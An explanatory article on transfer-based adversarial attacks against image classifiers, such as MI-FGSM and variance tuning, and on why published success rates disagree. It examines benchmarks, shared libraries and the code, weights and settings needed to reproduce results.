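# Public adversarial attack code and the reproducibility of transfer-attack results

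## What a transfer attack is and what its success rate depends on

A transfer attack makes a machine-learning model fail without access to its internals. The attacker works out a small change to an input using a model they hold, then submits the changed input to a different model, which often fails too. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Results are usually reported as the percentage of altered images that the second model gets wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred such attacks. Researchers often publish an attack's code so that other people can check the percentage, but the checks do not always agree.

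### Adversarial examples, surrogates and targets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) require that the classifier label the changed image differently from the original and that the distance between the two images stay below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. They measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255, a common choice, lets every value rise or fall by up to 16 levels.

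In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a change to an image using one model, the surrogate, and then gives the changed image to another, the target. Some other attacks on closed models query the target repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs, but a transfer attack doesn't need these queries. Transferability is the degree to which adversarial examples built on a surrogate also fool a target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute it to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image, so that a change which crosses one model's boundary tends to cross another's. Transferability is also a commercial concern. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the best-known pretrained classifiers are free and accurate, which gives web services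 a reason to build on them. An attacker can download the same classifiers and use them as surrogates.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "ambulance" for a photograph of a dog. Targeted attacks transfer much less well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) chose a random wrong class as the target for each image. They found that targeted attacks fooled the surrogate about as often as untargeted ones did, but their success rate on most other models was close to zero. The figures below are all for untargeted attacks.

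### From FGSM to MI-FGSM

Most of these attacks descend from one formula. Training a classifier relies on a loss function J(x, y), a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. An attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

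$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α = ε/T and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)), \qquad x_0 = x$$

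Dong and colleagues then added momentum. Their method, MI-FGSM (often just MI), keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from zero, and takes its direction from the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because they noticed that the gradient's scale varies a good deal between iterations.

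Suppose an image has three pixel values, (100, 150, 200). Let ε be 16 levels and T be 10, so that α is 1.6, and let μ be 1. If the first gradient is (0.10, −0.06, 0.04), dividing it by the sum of its absolute values, 0.20, gives g₁ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). The update then moves each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign in g₁, so the image becomes (101.6, 148.4, 201.6).

Now suppose the second gradient, computed at this new image, is (−0.02, −0.05, 0.03). Its absolute values add up to 0.10, so the normalised gradient is (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Adding the old total gives

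$$g_2 = 1 \cdot (0.5, -0.3, 0.2) + (-0.2, -0.5, 0.3) = (0.3, -0.8, 0.5)$$

The signs are again plus, minus, plus, so the image moves to (103.2, 146.8, 203.2). The second gradient's first entry is negative, but the momentum from the first step outweighs it. I-FGSM uses only the current gradient, so it would have returned the first pixel value to 100. Ten steps can move each value by at most 16, so this version stays within the budget without clipping. An attack with longer steps has to clip the image back within the budget as it goes.

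Momentum greatly improved transfer in the original experiments. Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier, as the surrogate. It was fooled by 72.3% of FGSM examples and by all of the I-FGSM and MI-FGSM examples. On the related Inception-v4, which the attack had not used, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Their explanation is that I-FGSM overfits, finding a change that exploits peculiarities of one model, and that momentum steadies the direction enough to avoid this. These methods are still in use. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) starts from the same three and describes the widely used projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point.

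Wang and He's variance tuning, which turns MI-FGSM into VMI-FGSM (or VMI), is one of many later additions. At each step it also computes gradients at N random points near the current image, averages them, and subtracts the gradient at the image itself. It adds that difference to the next step's gradient before normalising. Wang and He used N = 20, so each step took 21 gradient computations, compared with one for MI-FGSM. They drew the points from within 1.5 times the budget, so at ε = 16 each pixel value could change by up to 24 levels in either direction. In their experiments, the success rate against Inception-v4 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate rose from 43.6% to 71.7%, and VMI beat MI on every model other than the surrogate, for all four surrogates they tried.

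In that comparison, Wang and He's baseline success rate for MI-FGSM is 43.6%, about five points below the 48.8% that Dong and colleagues reported for the same pair of architectures, although Wang and He say they follow Dong and colleagues' attack settings.

### What stands behind one percentage

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of a set A of adversarial examples that the target model f gets wrong:

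$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a target that misclassifies 579 of 1,000 examples gives an ASR of 57.9%. The formula includes a target, a set of examples and their labels, but not how the examples were produced. Petrov and Hospedales described their measurement in more detail than most, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

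They first selected just under 500 photographs from five randomly chosen classes, using only images that five different classifiers all labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted images far from any decision boundary, so that random noise would seldom count as a successful attack. With looser selection criteria, the same attacks would presumably have had higher success rates.

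The success rate also depends on the surrogate's weights, the parameters learned in training. A name such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50 specifies only the layout of the layers, and one architecture can have several sets of weights. Petrov and Hospedales used the default weights supplied with Keras, a neural network library.

The experiments used attack code from two public libraries. FGSM and I-FGSM came from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and Carlini and Wagner's attack came from a slightly modified copy of Foolbox. The original I-FGSM algorithm clips the image after each step, but in the Toolbox this clipping was optional and off by default. The experiments ran the default version for 100 steps of size 1 and then clipped the finished images to a series of budgets. Another team could have clipped at every step and also reported its attack as "I-FGSM", though it would have run a different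 procedure.

An attack produces fractional pixel values, but common image formats store whole numbers. In the example above, 101.6 has to be rounded to 102 before the image can be saved as a PNG. Petrov and Hospedales rounded every image before testing it, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so that even the surrogate classifies the image correctly again.

The target then applies its own preprocessing. The VGG networks in Keras expect the colour channels in reverse order, with a fixed average subtracted from each, while the Inception networks expect values between −1 and 1. For Inception, Petrov and Hospedales describe dividing by 255, subtracting 2 and multiplying by 2, which yields numbers from −4 to −2. Subtracting 0.5 instead of 2 would give the range they state. The error is very likely only in the written description, but a reader who rebuilt the experiment from it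 would give the network values outside the range it expects. During the project, a Keras update also stopped the Inception models from accepting images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the experiment needs an older version such as 2.1.5.

Finally, the success rate depends on the scoring rule, which determines which examples are counted. Wang and colleagues' formula includes the whole set. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) includes only examples that fooled the surrogate, and calls the result the fooling rate.

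### Two tables that put the same attacks in opposite order

Yu et al. and Wang et al. both tested MI and VMI on VGG-16, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MI, success on VGG-16 | 61.96% | 57.9% |
| VMI, success on VGG-16 | 56.88% | 70.8% |
| MI, success on the surrogate | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| VMI, success on the surrogate | 99.06% | 99.6% |
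| Images | 5,000 from the ImageNet 2012 validation set | 1,000 from the "ImageNet-compatible" set |
| Selection | every surrogate in the study labels the clean image correctly | no such filter in the ASR formula |
| Image size for this pair | resized to 224 × 224 | resized from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 |
| Steps for MI and VMI | left to a supplement | 10 steps of 1.6/255 |
| Scoring rule | share of the examples that fooled the surrogate | share of all examples |

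Variance tuning lowers the success rate on VGG-16 by about five points in Yu and colleagues' figures but raises it by about thirteen in Wang and colleagues'. The disagreement extends to other models. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, Yu and colleagues found that VMI did worse than MI on 16 of 17 other models, while Wang and colleagues found that it did better on all 12 of theirs, including defended models. The gap between the studies is wider on Inception-v3, where VMI scores 25.02% in one and 57.3% in the other.

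The gaps between MI and VMI are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. If we assume each percentage comes from an independent sample, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1 point with 5,000 images and 2 points with 1,000, and each gap is at least five times its standard error.

The scoring rule cannot explain why the two attacks change order. VMI fooled Yu and colleagues' surrogate on 99.06% of 5,000 images, or 4,953, so leaving out the failures shifts the VMI figure by about half a point at most. The printed 56.88% corresponds to 2,844 images out of 5,000, and no whole number of images out of 4,953 rounds to it, so the table seems to give shares of the full set despite the definition in the text. Image selection is also an unlikely explanation. VGG-16 was one of Yu and colleagues' surrogates, so it had labelled every clean image correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues'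 formula also counts images that VGG-16 would have got wrong without any attack. That would raise both attacks' success rates together without changing their order.

Any remaining cause must affect one attack more than the other. Hyperparameters are an obvious candidate, but the preprint by Yu and colleagues does not fully report them. They state their settings for PGD, 40 steps of 2/255, and refer readers to a "Supplement B" for the details of each attack, but the preprint does not include that supplement. Its text therefore does not establish whether MI and VMI also ran for 40 steps, how many neighbouring points VMI sampled, or how far away those points were. The two groups may also have loaded different weights, since "ResNet-50" and "VGG-16" each name only an architecture. Their code may differ too, as even the published formulas for VMI do. Wang and He's 2021 algorithm corrects the current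 gradient with the variance from the previous step, while the formula in Wang and colleagues' review uses the variance at the current image and omits the factor that widens the neighbourhood.

In Wang and He's experiments, VMI and MI fooled their surrogate at rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, VMI's rate was almost a point lower than MI's on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches), VMI reached 95.14% and MI 100%. Yu and colleagues' VMI may have sampled too wide a neighbourhood for its number of steps, or its code may contain a fault. Transformers may also respond differently to variance tuning, which Wang and He had tested only on convolutional networks. The cause can't be identified from the tables alone. Someone would have to run both sets of settings in the same code,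 changing one item at a time.

### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a result means rerunning the original code and getting the same numbers, while replicating it means getting the same finding with new code or in a new setting. A result can be reproducible but fail to replicate, and the conflict over VMI may be an example. If a third group ran Yu and colleagues' code and got 56.88%, then ran Wang and colleagues' code and got 70.8%, it would have reproduced both results exactly, along with any programming faults, but nobody would yet know whether variance tuning helps.

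The claim worth testing in a replication is that VMI transfers better than MI under the same budget, since nobody should expect the exact figure of 70.8% to recur with other images and weights. The evidence for that claim is split. Wang and colleagues found that VMI did better with a surrogate that Wang and He had not used. This is a replication of a sort, but Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both papers, so the agreement carries less weight than an outsider's would. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares no author with the other two, did not find that VMI did better. Their result counts against the claim only to the extent that they ran VMI as its inventors intended, and whether they did depends on the settings missing from the preprint.

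## What the public repositories contain and what they make checkable

Code for the best-known transfer attacks is public, which lets outsiders investigate conflicts like the one over VMI. General attack libraries include a few transfer attacks among many other methods, and researchers also release code with individual papers. Since 2023, several groups have built collections specifically to compare transfer attacks.

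### General libraries and the case for a shared implementation

CleverHans is a free attack library built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes eleven attacks, including FGSM, I-FGSM (under the name "basic iterative method"), PGD and MI-FGSM. The report first came out in 2016 and was revised as the library grew, so the v2.1.0 version covers MI-FGSM, which dates from 2017.

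Papernot and colleagues argue that everyone should use the same attack code. If a laboratory reports that its new model still classifies 90% of adversarial examples correctly, the model may be hard to fool or the laboratory's version of the attack may be weak, and readers can't tell which from the percentage. If all laboratories run the same implementation, a difference between two models' scores can't come from different versions of the attack.

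The argument about defences also applies to papers that propose attacks. If a new attack beats MI-FGSM by ten points, it may be a better attack, or the paper may have used a poor implementation of MI-FGSM. Taking the baseline from a shared library makes the second explanation much less likely.

The report also goes too far in promising that users of CleverHans "can be assured" that high accuracy means a robust model. A shared implementation makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the attack strong. A model might withstand all eleven attacks and fail against a twelfth, and an error in the shared code would mislead every user in the same way.

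The CleverHans library raises the first part of its version number (the 2 in 2.1.0) for any bug fix that alters a benchmark figure. Under the usual convention, a bug fix raises the last part, and the first part goes up only when a change may break programs written for the older version. Results from CleverHans 2.0 and 2.1 should therefore be comparable, while results from 1.0 and 2.0 may not be. The release notes state whether older results still hold.

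Papernot and colleagues ask users to report the library version, the attacks and every parameter value. They recommend using the same version as an earlier paper when comparing results with it. Their example sentence for a results section names the version, FGSM, a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%, but no dataset. The library supplies neither test data nor preprocessing, so users have to describe both themselves, and the previous section showed how much such descriptions can omit.

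Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Petrov and Hospedales used, are also general libraries, as is Torchattacks, which works with PyTorch. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) complain that CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks cover very few transfer attacks, and that most of these are old methods now used only as baselines. They were presenting their own benchmark, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the CleverHans list supports their claim. MI-FGSM seems to be the only one of its eleven attacks designed mainly to transfer. The general libraries are good sources of baselines, but anyone checking a recent transfer attack will usually have to look elsewhere.

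### The 2017 competition and its thousand images

In 2017 the NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS, held a competition for adversarial attacks and defences. According to Papernot and colleagues, an iterative attack with momentum, run on several surrogates at once, won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests. Researchers still use images from the competition. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) identifies the competition as the source of the "ImageNet-compatible" set, which has 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with its correct label and a wrong label for targeted attacks to aim at.

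The image size suits the Inception networks, which normally take inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, while ResNet and VGG networks take 224 by 224. Inception networks also dominated the early papers, including those that introduced MI-FGSM and VMI. In *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) still took three of their four surrogates from the Inception family. Their eleven defences included one labelled "NIPS-r3", apparently after the competition, and three Inception networks trained partly on adversarial examples made on other models.

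The protocol also includes a budget of 16/255, usually with ten steps of 1.6/255. Wang and colleagues adopt these values as common practice and keep the same 1,000 images, which were suited to Inception networks, although their default surrogate is no longer an Inception network.

A fixed public set lets researchers test on the same photographs as an earlier paper without needing a published list of filenames. But researchers have now spent years looking for improvements on the same thousand images, and settings chosen by trial and error on this set may work slightly less well on other images.

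The change from TensorFlow to PyTorch makes older results harder to check. The adversarially trained Inception networks first circulated as TensorFlow files. In *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer ten networks in PyTorch, including seven from the Inception family, four of which are adversarially trained. They do not state where the weights came from or whether the PyTorch networks give the same outputs as the originals.

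A conversion has to preserve the padding at the edges of the image, the constants in the normalisation layers and the numbering of the classes, as well as the stored parameters. Comparing the two versions on unaltered images is a quick test. The test matters for attack results because a faulty conversion makes the network misclassify clean images, and a scoring rule that counts every wrong answer would include those errors in the attack's success rate.

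### Code for one paper and collections of many attacks

Code released with a single paper is the best record of what its authors did, and an outsider needs it to reproduce their numbers in the strict sense. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, 2024) links to the code for the L2T attack. The repository is called TransferAttack, like the collection that Wang and colleagues maintain, but belongs to a different account, which suggests that the L2T code was added to a copy of that collection. If so, L2T's baselines and those in the 2026 review share an implementation, and agreement between them would not rule out a common error.

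The collections aim to run many attacks under the same conditions. They include TransferAttackEval, from *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023); TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues; BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues; TAA-Bench, by Jin and colleagues; and the newest, *TransferBench*, by Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025). All five publish their code, but benchmarks almost have to, so they don't show how often ordinary attack papers do.

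| Collection | Described by | Transfer attacks | Models | Images | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransferAttackEval | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | 23 | 4 convolutional networks, 1 vision transformer, 11 defences | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set | ε = 16/255, enough steps to converge |
| TA-Bench | Li and colleagues, 2023 | more than 30 | 25 | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set | ε = 8/255, 100 steps of 1/255 |
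| BlackboxBench | Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | 30, plus 29 query attacks | for ImageNet, 5 surrogates and 17 targets | the 2017 competition set, and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | targeted and untargeted, with two measures of distance |
| TAA-Bench | Jin and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | 10 | none specified | chosen by the user in a configuration file |
| TransferBench | Brau and colleagues, 2025 | 15 | 11 targets | from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | the same query budget for every attack |
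| TransferAttack | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | more than 100 | 8 standard networks, 5 defences | the 2017 competition set | ε = 16/255, 10 steps of 1.6/255 (300 steps if targeted) |

TransferBench covers a slightly different problem, in which attacks build examples on several surrogates and may also query the target. Brau and colleagues therefore report the average number of queries per success alongside the success rate. Their website mentions 16 scenarios in one place and 6 in another. It describes three for ImageNet, so the 6 may be three for each of the two datasets.

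Signs of maintenance are patchy. The latest news item on the TransferBench site, dated 18 September 2025, is the paper's acceptance by NeurIPS. The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues now includes a defence from a 2024 conference, so they have updated it since 2023. Jin and colleagues promised in 2024 to keep adding new attacks to TAA-Bench.

Most of these collections contain new implementations of old attacks. BlackboxBench divides every transfer attack into the same four steps: transform the image, compute the gradient, derive a direction from it, and update the image in that direction. MI-FGSM changes only the third step, while an attack that randomly resizes the image changes only the first. The code for two attacks therefore differs only in the steps where the methods differ, which makes it fair to compare them.

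However, if a rewritten attack does worse than the original paper reported, the original figure may have been too high, or the rewriting may have left something out. An outsider can use a collection like this to replicate a finding, but needs the original code to reproduce a paper's exact numbers.

TAA-Bench illustrates another limitation. Jin and colleagues left out attacks with many adjustable settings, arguing that these make results uncertain and implementation difficult. That is sensible for a tool meant to be easy to use, but it excludes the attacks that most need checking. The paper reports no success rates, even though its title mentions benchmarking, so someone who runs the code has no published figure to compare with.

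### Two collections, one attack, different numbers

Results for the same attack can differ between the collections even though their code is public. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the target and a budget of 16/255, MI-FGSM succeeds on 37.4% of images in Wang and colleagues' results and on 55.8% in Zhao and colleagues'.

Image selection is easy to rule out as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues used only images that their four convolutional networks all classified correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues applied no such filter and counted every wrong answer. That should make Wang and colleagues' figure higher, but it is lower. The number of steps is also an unlikely cause, since Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM converges within ten steps and can get worse after that.

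Image size is a better candidate for explaining the gap. Wang and colleagues shrink all images to 224 by 224, while Zhao and colleagues prepare images at 299 by 299 for Inception-v3 and at 224 by 224 for ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues also say they do not preprocess adversarial images, so it isn't clear how they feed an image made on ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. The model weights may differ too. Both groups have published their code, so an outsider could check these details, then swap one setting at a time until the gap closes.

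The collections also add some evidence on variance tuning. Zhao and colleagues, a group that does not include Wang or He, tested each attack using only its central idea, so their version of variance tuning has no momentum. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 92.5% of images against VGG-19 and 67.1% against Inception-v3, compared with 72.7% and 43.6% for PGD. This supports Wang and He's view that variance tuning helps, but it does not show whether VMI beats MI, because neither attack tested uses momentum and variance tuning computes several gradients per step while PGD computes one.

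Li and colleagues' figures are harder to compare with the others because the researchers halve the perturbation budget to 8/255 and report the target models' accuracy rather than the attack's success rate. A lower number therefore means a stronger attack. They prefer accuracy because success rates usually count only images that every target classifies correctly before the attack, so adding a target would change the set of images.

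### What a rerun needs

With the code, an outsider can check that an attack is the procedure its authors describe. Printed formulas are a poor substitute. Papernot and colleagues print FGSM without the sign function that gives the method its name:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \nabla_x J$$

In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the first gradient was (0.10, −0.06, 0.04) and ε was 16 levels. FGSM changes the three pixel values by +16, −16 and +16. The printed formula would change them by +1.6, −0.96 and +0.64, and the attack would probably fail. This looks like an error in the text, and a reader with the code would soon notice it.

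Jin and colleagues' description of I-FGSM raises similar doubts. They use ε for the limit on the whole perturbation, but their formula also adds ε times the sign of the gradient at every step and includes no clipping. Taken literally, the formula could move a pixel value by 160 levels in ten steps at ε = 16. They also say that the attack may stop as soon as it achieves misclassification. Stopping once the surrogate is fooled would leave many images only just across the surrogate's boundary, and these would presumably transfer less well than images that had gone through all ten steps. Readers would need to check the code to find out which version TAA-Bench runs.

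The weights let an outsider confirm that two papers attacked the same model. Li and colleagues took all their networks from timm, a public library of pretrained image models, and Zheng and colleagues list the weight files they used along with each network's accuracy on clean images. If a downloaded network's accuracy on clean images differs noticeably from the reported figure, comparing attack results is premature.

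An image list lets readers compare results image by image. Li and colleagues promise to publish the filenames of their 5,000 images. Without the filenames, nobody could reproduce the set, because they drew it at random from the images that every target model classified correctly.

A missing image list matters less when the claim concerns a general pattern. Zheng and colleagues compared attack results across five random sets of 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, and concluded that such a set is varied enough to represent an attack's performance. Results still vary by chance by a couple of points between draws, so someone without the list can test a claimed advantage of 15 points but can learn little about one of 2 points from a single draw.

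The configuration records the budget, the number and size of the steps, and any settings specific to the attack. TAA-Bench keeps these values in a single text file. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their repository for each attack's settings, which works as long as readers know which version of the repository produced the published table. A configuration file also lets an outsider check whether the baselines were run for the same number of steps as the new attack. It doesn't show how the researchers chose the values. If they tried dozens of combinations on the test images and kept the best, the published figure will be too favourable even though a rerun will match it.

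Library versions matter for the same reasons that CleverHans numbers its releases, and because old code may not run on new software, as Petrov and Hospedales found with Keras. A list of versions helps an outsider tell whether a failed reproduction is due to an incorrect original result or outdated code.

Many attacks also use random numbers, for instance to pick a starting point or resize the image. Yuan and colleagues note that this randomness makes the resulting examples unstable, so they compute five randomly transformed copies at each step. Publishing the seed, the number that fixes the random sequence, lets an outsider repeat the same draws. Even then the images may not match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits of a gradient. When a gradient entry is close to zero, this may flip its sign and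 move the pixel value a full step in the opposite direction. An outsider would learn more about a small claimed advantage from several runs with different seeds than from one exact repeat.

Saved adversarial examples let an outsider check an attack's measured success rate without rerunning the attack. Anyone can measure the largest pixel change in a saved image compared with the original to confirm that it is within the budget, then submit the image to the target and count the errors. The saved images also help locate the cause when a reproduction gives a different success rate. If they give the published rate but newly generated images do not, the problem is in the attack code or its settings. If the saved images also give a different rate, the problem is in the target, the image handling or the scoring.

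Yu and colleagues' images would be especially useful in the VMI dispute, because an outsider could run them through Wang and colleagues' copy of VGG-16 and see whether VMI still did worse than MI. Storage is not a major obstacle, since 1,000 colour images of 299 by 299 pixels take up about 270 megabytes before compression.

### The ATTA case

Yuan and colleagues could not reproduce ATTA, an attack by Wu and colleagues that trains a neural network to transform images, because almost none of this material was available. They wanted to compare it with their own attack, the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL), which picks a combination of known transformations, such as scaling and rotation, to suit each image. In an appendix, they report that Wu and colleagues had not released their code, that the paper gave too little detail to rebuild the method, and that they wrote to ask for more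 but received no reply. They instead copied ATTA's published figures into their own table.

The figures puzzled them. Both attacks used Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Target | ATTA, as published | AITL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-101, no defence | 44.8% | 88.8% |
| HGD defence | 85.9% | 50.4% |
| R&P defence | 83.2% | 46.9% |
| NIPS-r3 defence | 89.5% | 59.9% |

ATTA appeared to do far better against defended models than against an ordinary one. Yuan and colleagues called this counterintuitive and suggested that ATTA had overfitted to the defences. They also noted that the ATTA paper's results for MI-FGSM and two other baselines differed considerably from those in other papers, including their own, and said that different experimental settings might be the reason.

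This account comes from a competing group. The copied figures put ATTA ahead of AITL on five of the six defences in the comparison, so Yuan and colleagues had an interest in questioning them. The ATTA group may have had reasons for withholding the code, and an unanswered email proves little. Baselines also often differ between papers. For example, two public collections differ by 18 points on MI-FGSM.

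The odd pattern may have an innocent explanation. R&P randomly resizes and pads an image before passing it to a classifier, so the success rate depends heavily on that classifier. In Zhao and colleagues' results with a ResNet-50 surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 98.6% of images against R&P but on only 78.1% against an undefended VGG-19. They probably placed the defence in front of ResNet-50 itself, the model used to craft the attack. If Wu and colleagues placed their defences in front of Inception-v3 or a closely related model, high success rates would be expected. Their code would show which classifier they used, and a set of saved adversarial images would let others test the attack against the same defences.

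## How implementations of the same attack differ

The best measurements of how much a reimplemented attack can differ from the original come from direct attacks, where the attacker computes gradients on the target itself instead of a surrogate. Two studies that share several authors have examined the code for these attacks closely. Some of the faults they found would also ruin a transfer attack, while others would hardly affect one.

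### 102 implementations of 20 attacks

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 20 gradient-based attacks, using every version they could get from six public libraries and, where it existed, the inventors' own code. The libraries were CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). This gave 102 implementations, counting an attack once for each distance measure it supports. All 102 ran against five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 35 also ran against four ImageNet classifiers. The paper reports over 800 configurations and a total of 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

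Every attack had the same query budget of 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes a gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit with a wrapper around the model, so they didn't have to edit the attacks' code. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found at any point, even if the attack returns a different one. Nearly all other settings stayed at each library's defaults.

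The benchmark looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Attacks such as PGD work within a fixed ε, so the benchmark runs them repeatedly, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrows the range of ε. Ten such runs share the 2,000 passes.

The resulting score is called optimality. For one model, it is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

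Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the perturbation budget, from 0 to ε₀. A* is the same area for an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. The limit ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack fools the model on every image. (The paper prints ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but its explanation fits only the accuracy on unaltered images.)

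Suppose a model classifies four images correctly. Attack A needs changes of 2, 4, 4 and 8 levels to fool it, and attack B needs 6, 2, 8 and 12. Taking the smaller change for each image, the best attack needs 2, 2, 4 and 8, so ε₀ is 8. Each area is the average change needed, with anything above 8 counted as 8. The areas are 4.5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for the best attack. Attack A therefore scores (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 4) = 87.5%, and attack B scores (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 50%. Adding a stronger attack later could lower both scores even if the code of A and B stayed the same. An attack's overall score is its average across models.

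### How far the versions diverge

Of the tested attacks that matter for transfer, PGD has the most versions. The table gives optimality on the five CIFAR-10 models with a limit on the largest change in any pixel value, as in most transfer studies.

| Target | PGD, AdvLib | PGD, Foolbox | PGD, Torchattacks | PGD, DeepRobust | PGD, ART | FGSM, five libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 96.9% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 77.4% | 56.2% |
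| Certified defence | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 62.1% |
| Defence that makes gradients noisy | 81.9% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.9% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 60.3% |

All five libraries that offer FGSM have identical scores for it on every model. FGSM takes a single step, which leaves programmers little to decide. PGD also needs a step size, a starting point and a clipping rule, and its scores differ by almost 20 points on the undefended network. No library is consistently better, since ART has the lowest PGD score on that network but the highest on two of the defended ones. The default step size is a plausible cause of the differences, because a step that suits one ε may be far too large or too small for another.

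The gaps are larger for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to restarts, which rerun the attack from new random starting points. ART used five starting points by default, while the original code and AdvLib used one. The extra runs used up the passes at large values of ε before the search could try smaller ones. With no cap on passes, more restarts would normally strengthen an attack, so the 26% reflects an unsuitable default under this budget and doesn't show that ART's code is faulty.

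On ImageNet, with the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. The original maximises cross-entropy, the standard training loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which compares the model's raw score for the correct class with its highest score for a wrong one. The paper mentions this difference but reports no run with the losses swapped. On the five CIFAR-10 models, the two versions differed by at most 7 points, so if the loss is responsible, its effect depends heavily on the target.

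In the detailed results from Cinà and colleagues, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. It was counted as successful on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already got wrong. When they ran images one at a time instead of in batches, the same library's version was among the best, with a score of about 98.5%, so the fault was probably in how it handled batches. The table lists the failed run's optimality as 66%, although the formula gives zero to an attack that changes nothing. The low scores for other failed runs may therefore be unreliable too.

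In a transfer experiment, an error like this would make the target's ordinary mistakes look like successful attacks. The error would be obvious from the success rate on the surrogate, which is a good reason to publish that rate even though it is weak evidence about transfer.

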